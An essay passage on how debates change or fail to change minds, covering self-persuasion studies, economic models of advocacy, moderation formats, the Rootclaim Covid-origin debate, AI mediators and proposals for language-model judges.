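### Coming to believe one's own side

Hamblin could treat commitment and belief as separate because he was designing a system of rules, but in people, committing to a position tends to lead to believing it.

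The psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard showed in 1955 that even a slight commitment makes people harder to sway. They asked participants to judge the lengths of lines after hearing other people give wrong answers. Participants who wrote down their own judgments before hearing the others went along with the group much less often, even if they expected to throw the paper away. This resistance helped them answer correctly because the group was wrong, but it would also have made them less likely to correct their own mistakes if the group had been right.

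Those participants had chosen their own answers. In a debating tournament, a random draw decides who argues which side, so any later difference in opinion must come from being given a side, not from choosing it. *Self-Persuasion* (Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele, 2022) used this random assignment to study whether people talk themselves into the position they have to defend. It surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four international competitions, two in person and two online. The debaters learned the motion and their side, prepared for 15 minutes without research, and then debated for about an hour.

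Schwardmann and colleagues measured three things just before and just after each debate. First, debaters estimated the probability that a factual statement helpful to one side was true. For a motion regretting free movement in the European Union, they estimated how likely it was that more than 35% of British respondents to a survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for the UK. Second, they estimated the chance that the teams arguing for the motion in other rooms would win, which reflects the strength of the case and not the speaker's skill. Accurate probabilities gave them a better chance of a cash prize. Third, they divided money between a neutral charity and one with a stake in the motion.

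Before anyone had spoken, debaters arguing for a motion rated factual claims that favoured it about 7 percentage points more likely to be true than their opponents did. They were also about 6 points more confident that the side for the motion would win in debates elsewhere. Each gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation. The difference in donations was too small to distinguish from chance. The effects were modest, on average about a fifth of the size of those in earlier laboratory studies.

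The debate did not undo these effects. The gap in factual beliefs fell from about 7 points to 5, which could easily be chance. Confidence could be measured after the debate only at the online tournaments, where the gap rose from about 7 points to 8. The gap in donations became large enough to detect. Schwardmann and colleagues calculate that they had a 79% chance of detecting the change if the factual gap had halved, so they might have missed a smaller improvement.

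Debaters did take in some of the other side's arguments, though. At the online tournaments, they could name an average of 3.5 afterwards, up from 2.8. The debates also reduced the political disagreement that debaters arrived with. Beforehand, those whose politics suited a motion leaned about 4.6 points further towards the facts that favoured it than other debaters did, and afterwards only 1.4 points further. Left and right moved closer together, but the two teams did not. Schwardmann and colleagues suggest that this is because debaters had to defend their assigned side for the whole hour, often against their own politics.

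The bias lasted at least until the next day, when the gap in factual beliefs was still about 4 points, according to Schwardmann and colleagues' online appendix. More experienced debaters showed about half as much bias as the others in their factual beliefs, but just as much in their confidence. The tournament judges predicted the bias when asked, and overestimated its effect on factual beliefs, so knowing about the bias evidently does not prevent it.

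How much accuracy did taking a side cost? A debater who put the probability of a statement at r% won the prize with a chance of

1 − (R − r/100)²

where R is 1 if the statement was true and 0 if it was false. On this rule, debaters at the online tournaments had about a 65% chance of winning, compared with 69% for judges who answered the same questions without having a side. But anyone who said 50% every time would have had a 75% chance. Both groups were therefore too sure of themselves, and overconfidence seems to have cost the debaters more than taking a side did.

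Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues (2024), in *Replicating Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (AER 2022)*, reanalysed the data and found that the main results held under several alternative methods. They also found that people arguing for a motion moved 9.3 points from their starting beliefs, while people arguing against moved only 1.5, which could be chance. The original study compared the debaters with judges instead, and concluded that both sides persuaded themselves equally. The disagreement is unresolved. The effect also varied by topic. It was more than three times the average for a motion on hiring private military companies to fight terrorism, and close to zero for several others.

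### Why people argue with a bias

One cause is the way people prepare. On average, the debaters came up with almost one more argument for their own side than for the other, and Schwardmann and colleagues estimate that this imbalance explains 44% of the bias in confidence but only 14% of the bias about facts. Someone who has spent fifteen minutes finding reasons to fund geoengineering may forget that she did not look for reasons against it.

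The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber think this one-sidedness serves the purpose of reasoning. In their argumentative theory, set out in 2011, people evolved the ability to reason mainly to persuade others and to assess what others tell them. They therefore look for arguments that support their own side, and persuade themselves as a by-product. Mercier and Sperber also hold that people judge others' arguments more strictly than their own. If so, a debate between biased people can divide the work efficiently, because each side searches for its own best arguments and relies on the other to reject the bad ones.

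Some critics doubt that reasoning evolved for persuasion, since people also reason alone, for example when planning a journey. For debate, it matters more whether people judge other people's arguments well. They seem to in puzzles such as the Wason card task, where one person who sees the answer can convince a group. The evidence is less encouraging on political questions, where experiments going back to a 1979 study by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper found that people who read evidence against their views could end up holding them more strongly. The tournament debaters fell somewhere in between, since they learned the other side's arguments but stayed about as biased as before.

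William von Hippel and Robert Trivers have a different explanation. They argue that people deceive themselves because someone who believes what she says shows fewer signs of nerves and is therefore more convincing. *persuasion and self persuasion* (2020), a post by two of the researchers behind the tournament study, describes a laboratory experiment that supports this. People became more confident about their performance on an intelligence test when they learned that they could earn money by persuading others that they had done well, and greater confidence made them more persuasive. In the tournaments, speakers whose prior beliefs happened to suit their side scored slightly higher, but the result was weak enough to be chance. (The same seems to be true of AI debaters, which Carro, in *Are AI debaters more persuasive when they believe what they're arguing?*, found to be more persuasive when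 their assigned side matched their prior beliefs.)

Sincere and assigned advocates also affect their listeners differently. Groups that worry about agreeing too easily sometimes appoint a devil's advocate, who argues against the majority whatever he thinks. In a 2001 study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, people who faced a genuine dissenter produced more and better solutions to a problem than people who faced a devil's advocate. In related work, they found that a devil's advocate could even lead people to think of further support for their original view. This may be because people easily dismiss an objection the speaker doesn't believe, and because someone playing a role has no reason to persist. Still, producing more ideas doesn't ensure that a group chooses the right one, and a sincere dissenter has had longer to persuade himself of his position.

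### When biased advocates reveal the facts

Even if neither debater learns anything, a judge or audience might. Two economic models describe when competition between biased parties leads to a good decision.

*Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, 1986) analyses people who can withhold facts but cannot lie about them. For example, suppose a woman selling her house knows the roof leaks and does not mention it. A shrewd buyer treats her silence as bad news, because she would have shown him a good survey if she had one. A naive buyer assumes the roof is fine. But a neighbour who knows about the leak and wants the house himself has a reason to tell the naive buyer, who then learns as much as the shrewd one.

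More generally, a naive judge reaches the same decision as a fully informed one if, for every wrong decision, at least one informed party prefers the right decision and can prove the relevant facts. Disagreement between the parties is not enough. If the neighbour is the seller's brother, or has never been inside the house, the buyer will not hear about the roof. Two political candidates who took money from the same donor may attack each other throughout a debate without mentioning him. The judge must also be able to catch lies, which many judges of technical questions can't do.

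In *Advocates* (1999), Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole use a model of effort to explain why one might hire two biased investigators instead of one neutral one. Suppose a council can widen a road, close it or leave it alone. The council can see what evidence an investigator brings but not how hard she looked, so it pays her only if her evidence leads it to widen or close the road. A search for reasons to widen the road has a 40% chance of finding something, and so does a search for reasons to close it. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and the council leaves the road alone.

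A single investigator who makes one search has a 40% chance of earning her fee. If she makes both searches, her chance is 2 × 0.4 × 0.6, or 48%. The second search is as much work as the first but adds only 8 percentage points, so she will be tempted to skip it. If the council instead hires two advocates and pays each one only if her side wins, each advocate's search raises her chance of a fee from 0 to 0.4 × 0.6, or 24%, as long as the other is also searching. A fee a third of the size is therefore enough to make each of them search.

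If x is the chance that a search succeeds, the second search is worth x(1 − 2x) to the single investigator, while each advocate's search is worth x(1 − x), which is always larger. Once x reaches one half, the single investigator gains nothing from looking at the other side, however large the fee. An advocate may hide evidence she finds against her own case, but this does less damage if her opponent is likely to find it too.

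Both proofs are about idealised people and concern the quality of the decision. They don't predict that the advocates will agree, so they fit the tournament evidence better than the theories of rational agreement do. But the tournament debaters had fifteen minutes and could not do research, so their competition could not reveal much that people in the room didn't already know. Advocates with several days and a library are closer to the ones in Dewatripont and Tirole's model.

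### Limiting the harm

Several proposed methods aim to keep debaters accountable for their claims without making them reluctant to change their minds. The simplest is to have each debater write down, before the debate starts, how likely she thinks her position is to be true. A debater who writes down 70% can drop to 55% without a humiliating reversal, and she can't later claim she was undecided all along.

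The tournament study partly tests this. At the online events, debaters gave probabilities for a set of factual statements before they knew the motions, then answered the same questions on the second day. They still showed the 4-point bias towards their assigned sides, even though a wish to be consistent should have kept their answers steady. However, they gave their answers privately to researchers, and nobody reminded them of their earlier figures or asked them to explain a change. Most of the benefit would probably come from being reminded and having to explain.

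Betting makes it cost money to be wrong. Schwardmann and colleagues tested something close to a bet when they varied the prize for accuracy between 5 and 50 euros. The larger prize had no detectable effect on the bias about facts. It may have reduced the bias in confidence, from about 9 points to 5, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. Perhaps 50 euros is too little, or perhaps people who have sincerely persuaded themselves see no reason to answer differently. A bet on a fact rewards being right, but a bet on a judge's verdict, as in the Rootclaim wager on the origin of Covid-19, rewards convincing the judge.

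A third approach is to make people argue for their opponents' view. In *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025) turned Caplan's test into an experiment with 203 people, mostly students. They randomly assigned each participant to defend either their own view or the opposite one on issues such as abortion law. Some wrote a statement, while others prepared for 25 minutes and then debated in an anonymous text chat. To win, participants had to convince other participants both that their argument was better and that they believed it.

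In a study by Gamba and colleagues, people who argued for the side opposite their own moved towards it, by 0.91 standard deviations if they wrote and 0.51 if they debated. Some of the movement remained two to six weeks later. Both groups also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, an effect that lasted until the follow-up for those who debated but faded for those who wrote. The comparison between writing and debate is weak because the researchers ran all the debate sessions first instead of assigning people at random. Winning made no difference to how far people moved, so arguing the other side convincingly may show that someone understands it without being what changes their mind.

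Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite in *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*. They asked 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view on a political issue, most of them with an AI chatbot that took the other side. The people who defended their own view moved further away from it, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and their feelings about the two camps also became less divided. This is probably because they heard the chatbot's case against their view, while those arguing against their own view heard the chatbot defend what they already thought. A collaborative tone helped those arguing against their own view. A bonus payment did not make people less hostile to the other side, although those arguing against their own view reported understanding the other side better when offered one.

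Both experiments measured attitudes, not whether anyone came closer to the truth. In the study by Gamba and colleagues, people who had to defend the opposite side moved towards it, much as the tournament debaters moved towards the sides they drew. This shift is useful for someone who has never taken the other side seriously, but it would move a person who was right to begin with towards an error. Restating an opponent's position before answering it is milder than arguing for it and might improve understanding with less self-persuasion, but neither study tested that.

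The "anti-debate" combines several of these ideas. In *Anti-Debate*, Liv Boeree (2026) presented one between Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the policy writer Dean Ball, on whether government should regulate advanced AI or leave it to the market and technology executives. They began with an ordinary debate, and then each had to make the best case for the other's view, attack his own arguments, and look for a synthesis or a new solution. This order seems sensible because each man stated a position before he began to soften it. Boeree calls the format experimental and reports no measurements of what it changed. The two were unusually good candidates for a synthesis because they had already appeared together on The Cognitive Revolution's *AGI Lab Transparency Requirements & Whistleblower Protections*.

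Temple's debate policy commits him to a procedure but leaves him free to change his conclusions. He promises in writing to debate anyone who thinks he is wrongly ignoring a criticism, if they accept his conditions, which include steps both sides must take before either can leave. He expects that breaking the promise would damage his reputation. He chose a written rule because he does not trust himself to tell, in the moment, whether he wants to leave a debate for a good reason or because he is losing. He says the policy also saves him time. He used to continue with weak critics in case a later argument was good, but now he can stop, because anyone he has misjudged can invoke the policy.

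Temple's evidence for the policy is his own experience. He reports that the people whose arguments he considered poor did not want to agree to any formal rules, and he takes this as a sign that the conditions filter out unserious critics. But he wrote the policy because he might misjudge critics, so he cannot safely use his judgment of them to show that the filter works. An expert with a decisive objection but only ten spare minutes might also decline a structured debate, and Temple would then stay wrong without breaking his promise.

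## What moderators, rules and judges contribute

People who take no side in a debate can keep order, keep the debaters to the question, check facts, and decide the outcome. At a village meeting about closing an old footbridge, the chair cuts off a man who keeps interrupting, then reminds a woman that she hasn't said who would pay for repairs. The clerk looks up the last inspection report, and at the end the councillors vote.

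A chair can keep order without knowing the subject, but needs some knowledge of it to notice when a speaker has dodged a question, such as one about a bridge's load limits. If the chair also has a vote, speakers may take her hard questions as a sign of which way she leans and start arguing with her instead of their opponents. Some forums therefore separate moderating from judging. On ChangeMyView, for example, volunteers enforce the rules but don't decide who is right.

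### Keeping order and pressing for answers

A debater has to listen, remember and compose a reply all at once. tsvibt suggests giving part of this work to assistants. Some would check simple claims, find the exact wording of a source, and keep a map of each side's claims, definitions and cruxes on a big screen. One or two facilitators would ask each debater to paraphrase the other, point out when the two were using a word differently, and bring them back to threads they had dropped. They would also say when a debater had evaded a question, and tell one debater to wait while the other was struggling with a thought.

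tsvibt calls the list armchair speculation, not tested advice, and proposes trying it first on concrete questions with plenty of data, such as whether to take a particular food supplement. Linguistic theories would come later, and public policy last. This order has the advantage that organisers could sometimes find out whether the help had led to better answers.

The list also recommends free-flowing talk instead of alternating speeches of fixed length, and some readers objected. One, who had held a leadership role in a small political party, said that without time limits the more skilled or more ruthless speaker tends to dominate. This reader preferred structured rounds, with a limit on the number of claims in each but no limit on the number of rounds. Another replied that debates often make progress when someone gets frustrated, stops everything and insists on clarifying one point, which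 a strict timetable would prevent. As a compromise, each debater could have 20 minutes in complete control, free to ask questions and cut off the answers, before the other took a turn. A third thought a moderator could deal with domination by pausing the talk to let the other person respond.

Supporters of timed turns want to stop one person from taking all the time, but timed turns also let a debater fill her ten minutes without answering the question. Supporters of free talk want her opponent to be able to interrupt and demand an answer, which works only if he is bold enough. The 20-minute blocks seem the most promising arrangement because they protect both each debater's time and the right to insist on an answer, though a timid questioner would still waste his block.

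*Debate experiments* describes several formats that Young tried on live audiences. He suspected that debaters avoid admitting mistakes to protect their status. At The Curve, a conference on AI, he moderated two debates more firmly than usual and tried to give each side blocks of time in control. He rated them "okay but not great". Both took a long time to reach the main disagreement, and one pair, Dean Ball and Gabriel Weil, said they hadn't really understood each other's positions beforehand. They also didn't much want to be moderated, and Young thought Ball spent too much of the time on the defensive.

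Young then tried giving the status to someone else. At another conference, LessOnline, he staged ten-minute debates as a royal court, in which a king or queen set the topic, two knights argued it and a fool asked questions. The knights seemed less concerned with their own positions than debaters in other quick formats were, perhaps because they were partly playing a game.

Young was happiest with a panel on the future of the Democratic Party. Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind LessOnline, was the only questioner, and Young's job was to protect Habryka's time and attention. When a panellist was about to answer a question from the audience, Young asked Habryka whether he was interested. Habryka said no, so the panel moved on. Later the room sat in silence while Habryka thought. Young now believes the most important thing is an investigator who knows the subject and will hold people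 to difficult questions.

This view is plausible, but Young judged whether the events felt lively and worth hearing, and did not measure whether anyone ended up better informed. Relying on one questioner also makes a discussion depend on that person's interests. If Habryka had a blind spot about the Democratic Party, the audience member he turned down might have noticed it. And an investigator can only press on points he knows about. At a discussion of China between Steve Hsu and Noah Smith, Young felt that nobody pinned Hsu down on specific facts, and Smith had said he was no expert.

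### How a rule about replies can inform a judge

The rules of a debate can sometimes reduce the amount of investigation needed. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) models a listener who has to choose between two options but has too little time to hear all the evidence. In one example, an expert has written a report for each weekday, saying which of two television channels has the better programmes that day. Ann argues for channel A and Ben for channel B, and both have read all five reports. The listener wants the channel that is better on most days but has time for only two reports. Neither debater can lie about a report, and neither may cite one that helps the other side.

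The rules can be compared by how many of the 32 possible sets of reports lead the listener to choose wrongly. If Ann speaks alone and wins by citing any two reports in her favour, the listener chooses wrongly in the ten cases where channel A is better on exactly two days. A stricter rule, under which Ann must cite two days from Monday to Wednesday or both Thursday and Friday, reduces the mistakes to four. If Ann and Ben each cite one report at the same moment, even the best rule leaves an average of five. But if Ann cites a report and Ben then replies, the following rule leaves only three.

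| Ann cites | Ben wins only if he replies with |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose Ann says "Monday" and Ben replies "Thursday". The listener now knows that Monday favours Ann and Thursday favours Ben. She can also infer that Tuesday favours Ann, because Ben would have won by citing it if it had favoured him. If each had handed over a favourable report, with no rule about which reports counted as replies, she would have learned about two days instead of three.

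Under this rule, Ann wins if she opens with Monday and Ben replies with Wednesday, and she also wins if she opens with Wednesday and he replies with Monday. Neither report counts as a rebuttal to the other, although both carry the same amount of information. Glazer and Rubinstein argue that an apparent rhetorical fallacy can therefore be part of a sensible set of rules.

People seem to expect counterevidence to be close to the evidence it answers. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 students whether they would answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday or one about Thursday, if both were in their favour, and about 69% chose Wednesday. In another question, an opponent had shown that education was getting worse in Bangkok, and students could reply with evidence of improvement in Manila, Mexico City, Cairo or Brussels. Half of the 38 students chose Manila, though geography was irrelevant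 to the argument. Glazer and Rubinstein note in *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* that people in debates often mean more than they literally say. A debater who answers Bangkok with Brussels may seem to admit that the evidence from Manila is against him.

However, a simple rule about replies can do more harm than good. If debaters must answer a Far Eastern city with another Far Eastern city, and any other city with one outside the Far East, the listener makes seven mistakes, more than with one speaker and a well-chosen rule. The rule in the table leads to fewer mistakes, but nobody would come up with it during a meeting.

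Glazer and Rubinstein also mention a much better arrangement, which they set aside because they wanted to study arguments and counterarguments. Ann names three days on which she says channel A is better, and Ben wins if he can show she is wrong about one of them. The listener never makes a mistake and needs to check at most one report. This works only because Ben knows all the reports and can produce the one that refutes her. In a debate about a new medicine, a debater might know that one of an opponent's three claims was false but be unable to prove it.

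### The Rootclaim debate

The debate over the origin of Covid-19 that ended in early 2024 had expert judges, long cross-examination and large stakes. Saar Wilf, an Israeli entrepreneur, had founded Rootclaim to settle disputed questions by estimating how probable each piece of evidence would be under each explanation. Rootclaim had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. Wilf offered to bet $100,000 on any of Rootclaim's conclusions, and Rootclaim required both sides to put their stakes in escrow before starting.

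Peter Miller, a programmer and mountaineer with no debating experience, accepted. He had begun somewhere between neutral and favourable towards the laboratory theory, but by then was more than 90% sure that the virus had spread to people from animals. The money was a large part of his savings. According to *Practically-A-Book Review*, Scott Alexander's account of the debate on Astral Codex Ten, Miller put the chance that a fair judge would side with him at about 80%. He reasoned that if two judges decided independently, he had only a 4% chance of losing both (20% of 20%). But both judges were going to watch the same performance, so if he had frozen, as he feared, he might well have lost both.

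The two men advertised for judges on a forum for Alexander's readers and agreed on two. Will van Treuren was a pharmaceutical entrepreneur with a Stanford doctorate and a background in bacteriology and immunology. Eric Stansifer was an applied mathematician with a doctorate from MIT and experience in mathematical virology. Each received $5,000 for roughly 100 hours of work, spending about 15 hours watching and moderating the debate and the rest checking claims and writing decisions. They therefore did all four jobs, though they seem to have done much of the fact-checking after the debaters had finished.

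The debate had three video sessions, on the early cases, the genetics of the virus, and how to weigh the evidence. Each began with about an hour and a half of prepared arguments, followed by some three hours of questions from the judges and between the debaters. Yuri Deigin, a biotech entrepreneur, took Wilf's place for the session on genetics. The debaters shared slides ten days before each session, and questions and replies went back and forth in writing before they met.

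Miller's main argument was about the Huanan seafood market. The first officially confirmed patient was a vendor there, as were the next four, and half of the first 40 had a connection to it. Since only about 1 in 10,000 people in Wuhan worked at the market, he thought it would be an extraordinary coincidence for a laboratory leak to be detected there first. Wilf replied that doctors had looked for patients with links to the market, and that a crowded, badly ventilated building was a natural place for an infection brought from elsewhere to spread.

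Deigin's strongest evidence was a short stretch of the virus's genetic code that helps it infect human airways. No other known virus in its immediate family has such a stretch. Two years before the pandemic, the Wuhan Institute of Virology had joined American scientists in proposing to add such stretches to bat viruses. Miller answered that the proposal was never funded and that, under its terms, the American laboratory would have done that part of the work. He also argued that the stretch was an odd design that virologists at the time would have expected to work badly.

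Cross-examination let the judges see the evidence for particular claims. For instance, Wilf cited a Mr Chen, who had no link to the market and seemed to have fallen ill on 8 December, before the first vendor. Miller said that Chen had gone to hospital that day with a dental problem and caught Covid-19 there on the 16th. Wilf objected that this rested on an anonymous interview, and that in any case whoever infected Chen must have had the virus earlier. The point was not settled, but the judges now knew which date was in dispute and how good the source for it was.

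Both judges decided for Miller. Stansifer explained his decision in 30,000 words and van Treuren in 10,000. Each included a calculation of probabilities in Rootclaim's style, but neither relied on it. Stansifer doubted that the method was appropriate, and added his numbers because it seemed fair after he had criticised Rootclaim's at length. Van Treuren reasoned the question through informally, did the calculation separately, and was relieved when the two approaches agreed.

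Wilf did not change his mind, and by the end of the debate Rootclaim had raised its probability of a laboratory leak. In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results*, Wilf (2024) blames the result on how the judges combined the numbers. He had avoided extreme figures to allow for errors in his own reasoning. He used 1 in 20 for the chance that the unusual genetic stretch arose naturally, though he thought he could have used 1 in a million. Miller used 1 in 10,000 for the market evidence. Taken at face value, these figures make the market evidence 500 times as strong as the genetic evidence, but with Wilf's unadjusted figure the genetic evidence would be 100 times stronger than the market evidence. Wilf says that when the judges could not choose between the sides, they ended up with something like an average, which rewarded the less cautious debater.

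The complaint is valid as a criticism of asking judges to combine two advocates' numbers, but it doesn't explain the verdict well, since both judges said the numbers were secondary. The method also failed to produce agreement. Astral Codex Ten compared estimates from the two debaters, the two judges, Alexander and another viewer, and the highest and lowest differed by 23 orders of magnitude. Most of that range came from a slide in which Miller multiplied about twenty separate improbabilities. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander accepts that Miller meant those odds entirely as a provocation. Without the two debaters, the estimates still differed by a factor of 50.

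Wilf also thought that Miller's skill had mattered too much. Miller remembered the details of every study and had slides ready for almost any challenge. In his closing argument, Wilf conceded that Miller probably knew more about the subject than anyone else in the world. Wilf would like another debate to be in writing, with the judges reporting their thinking more often. Alexander sympathised but doubted that either change would have altered the result. Miller declined a rematch.

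Opinion in the audience shifted too. Alexander, who was paid $1,000 to hold the stakes, went from about 50% to 90% in favour of an animal origin. Traders on the prediction site Manifold first gave the laboratory side a 70% chance of winning the debate, then swung heavily towards Miller as the videos appeared. But in a separate market on whether the laboratory theory was true, the probability fell only from about 70% to 60%. Perhaps most people in that market hadn't watched the debate, or perhaps they thought Miller had argued better but was wrong.

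The verdict has some outside support. At about the same time, a group of forecasters with strong records put the odds at 75 to 25 for an animal origin, and a survey of 168 scientists also favoured it. The forecasters had listed the debate among their most interesting sources, so their opinion was not wholly independent of it. The dispute continued after the verdict. *COVID origins debate* (Wilf, 2024) replied to Alexander's account that April, and Weissman (2026) still argues that the virus had spread elsewhere before it reached the market, and considers a laboratory origin much more probable.

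Alexander attributes the debate's success mainly to the judges, and thinks such judges are hard to find. The stake must be large enough that both sides will pay for expertise, and intelligent people must still be undecided on the question. In a debate about whether the Earth is flat, any competent judge would already have an opinion, and someone without one would be too strange to trust. Wilf had also accepted a challenge from Steve Kirsch, a wealthy opponent of vaccines, but a year later the two were still arguing about who should judge it.

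### Moderated deliberation

Some moderated discussions have no winner and don't require participants to agree. In a deliberative poll, a method devised by the political scientist James Fishkin, organisers survey a random sample of citizens and give them balanced briefing papers. The citizens then talk in small groups with trained moderators, question experts, and take the survey again.

In 2019, more than 500 registered voters spent a long weekend discussing five national issues at an event called America in One Room. Fishkin, Siu and colleagues (2021) reported in *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* that Democrats and Republicans moved much closer to each other on policy and became much less hostile to each other. A control group answered the same surveys without attending, so events in the news are unlikely to explain the difference. But the participants had moderators,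 briefing papers, experts and several days together, and the comparison doesn't separate the effects of these. If the moderators only made sure that everyone spoke, they might have contributed less than the shared meals did. As with the rent-control chats, the issues also had no agreed correct answers against which to check whether participants' views improved.

The Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in *Science* in 2024, used a language model as a mediator. Each member of a group wrote an opinion on a political question, and the model drafted a statement meant to win the whole group's support. The members criticised the draft, and the model revised it. In experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the model's statements to those written by human mediators, and their views often moved closer together afterwards.

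This is mediation more than debate, because the members responded to the draft and not to each other. It also leaves out fact-checking. If everyone in a group believes that crime has doubled when it has fallen, even a clear and fair summary of their views will include the mistake. People also sometimes all accept a statement because it is vague enough for each to read it differently, and then the disagreement will return when someone has to act on it.

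### A language model as judge

The economist Robin Hanson suggests letting a language model judge policy debates. In Overcoming Bias' *LLM-judged policy debates*, he argues that conventional wisdom on many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who say so face accusations of political bias. A language model asked about a policy usually repeats the conventional view, but it has also learned many of these details. Hanson hopes that debaters could make it address the conflict between the two.

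Two debaters choose a policy claim and a model. The debaters and the model each write an initial position of up to about 100 words, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then has a set time, such as one day, to submit an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert work. The model responds with its own analysis and a new position. After three such cycles, it gives a verdict. Each side would write up to 6,000 words over about three days, far less than either Rootclaim judge wrote in deciding. The participants could avoid arguing about values each time by agreeing in advance to train the model on a framework such as economic efficiency.

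The model's written opening position is useful because anyone can compare it with the verdict to see how much the model's view changed and which submission changed it. With human judges, people usually have to guess. The organisers could also give the same texts to several models, or to one model several times with the order of the debaters reversed, to check whether the verdict depended on incidental details of presentation. Hanson doesn't propose this, but it would cost very little, whereas a second pair of Rootclaim judges would have cost another $10,000.

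Two commenters were unconvinced. One thought language models were too easy to manipulate, so the contest would become a search for magic phrases. The objection is serious because a debater could practise on the same model in private until he found wording that worked, which no one could do with van Treuren or Stansifer. Keeping the choice of model secret until the debaters had submitted their texts would make this harder. Experiments on debates between AI systems have measured some of the errors that model judges make.

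The other commenter disputed Hanson's claim that people are less likely to accuse a model of political bias. The commenter said that all sides already make this accusation, and that nobody can refute it because nobody can trace how a model reaches its answer. The commenter also saw bias coming from both the text a model learns from and the filters its maker adds. If the losing side can dismiss a model's verdict as easily as an expert's, Hanson's scheme loses much of its purpose. The debaters would have agreed on the judge beforehand, but that may not prevent this, since Wilf had also agreed beforehand on who would judge his debate.

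## Written exchange over days and weeks

Temple expects debates to reach a conclusion more often when people write to each other over several days. Since 2008, several groups have argued in writing for weeks or months, and a few recorded what participants believed at the start and end.

### What the extra time allows

Two members of a gardening club disagree about whether a weedkiller harms bees. In conversation, one says that scientists have shown it does, and the other can only believe or doubt her. By email, he can ask which scientists and read their paper that evening. He may find that they used forty times the dose a gardener would. If they used the normal dose, he has a night to get used to the idea before he concedes.

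A written exchange also preserves both sides' exact words. If Marta and Jon had argued about the village library by letter, Jon could have copied out her two statements about Saturdays side by side without relying on his memory, and she could not have said he had misheard her. Their letters would have served as Hamblin's commitment store without anyone having to keep a list.

Editing lets debaters remove insults and replace weak arguments, but it also lets them hide their doubts. A speaker who hesitates shows that an objection troubles her, whereas a writer can spend two days finding a way around it. The tournament debaters that Schwardmann and colleagues studied grew more confident of their assigned sides after only fifteen minutes of preparation. Having two days to reply may not make people more open-minded unless they spend some of that time looking for evidence against their own position.

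tsvibt recommends holding several conversations on the same topic, because debaters sometimes need to go away and collect data, find a shorter answer to a criticism, or think over the other side's concepts. One reader of the post replied that some of the problems of debate vanish in a text forum where people answer at different times. This reader wanted a flag on each claim that a deeper investigation had refuted, with the name of whoever investigated it. Such flags would save people from refuting the same claim every week, but somebody would have to decide when a refutation had succeeded, and that person would in effect be a judge.

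### What it costs

A debater who has days to reply may never do so. An exchange of five messages each, which Temple would call short, needs nine replies. If each person has a 95% chance of answering any given message, that exchange has about a 63% chance of finishing. An exchange of fifteen messages each needs 29 replies and has only about a 23% chance. People are also more likely to stop when they are losing or bored, so the exchanges that finish are not a fair sample of those that began.

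Misunderstandings take longer to clear up in a written exchange. In conversation, someone can ask "which bill do you mean?" and get an answer within seconds. By letter it takes days, so most people guess. If they guess wrong, they may write a careful page about the wrong bill and then be puzzled by the reply.

The number of open points also tends to grow. If the first message raises three points and each reply to a point raises three more, the fourth message would contain 81 points and, at 100 words a point, be 8,100 words long. In speech, people drop most points because they forget them or run out of time, but a writer can see them all on the page and may feel obliged to answer.

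Someone must therefore decide which points to drop. If the debaters decide, each will be tempted to drop the points they are losing. Silence on a point is also ambiguous, since it could mean that the writer concedes it, thinks it trivial or overlooked it. Debaters can avoid some of these problems by saying why they are dropping a point, for example because it would not change their conclusion either way. They can also agree to pursue only the one point that each side thinks matters most.

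### Two designs that control the exchange

In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to collect expert forecasts, participants communicate through an organiser. Each expert answers a questionnaire alone and in writing. The organiser then sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, often with the median and some of the reasons behind unusual estimates. The experts revise their answers, and the rounds continue until the answers stop changing much.

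Anonymity lets a junior researcher contradict a professor, and lets the professor change her mind without anyone noticing. But the experts can't question each other directly, and they depend on the organiser to pass on the reasons that matter. Their estimates usually converge, though people who see a median may move towards it whether or not it is right. At RAND in the late 1960s, Norman Dalkey tested whether convergence meant greater accuracy, using questions whose answers he could look up in an almanac. The feedback made the group's estimates more accurate more often than not, so the method seems to do more than produce conformity, at least on that kind of fact.

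A reader commenting on tsvibt's post proposed that two sides exchange statements and revise them daily, each within a limit of 10,000 words. Once a writer reaches the limit, each new rebuttal must replace something else, so she has a reason to drop her weakest points. An intermediary can hold the two texts until both have arrived, so neither writer sees the other's before submitting her own. The reader expected the revisions to end in a kind of Nash equilibrium, where neither side can do better by changing only its own text.

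The two writers may never reach a point where neither wants to change their text. Suppose one writer adds a page refuting a claim about costs. The other deletes the claim, which makes the page useless, so she cuts it to save space. He can then put the claim back. Publishing every draft along with the final texts would discourage this and let readers see which claims each side had abandoned. Even so, the public would have to read 20,000 words and decide who was right without any help.

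### Debates on blogs and forums

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, spent several weeks arguing on Overcoming Bias, the blog they then shared. They disagreed about whether a single AI project might improve itself so quickly that it would overtake the rest of the world. They posted when they liked, without a moderator, a judge or a word limit. Hanson reasoned from the history of economic growth, in which improvements come from many places and spread. Yudkowsky thought this history was a poor guide to a machine that could redesign itself. By the end, each could say why he distrusted the other's way of reasoning, but neither had changed his mind on the main question. They debated it again in person in 2011.

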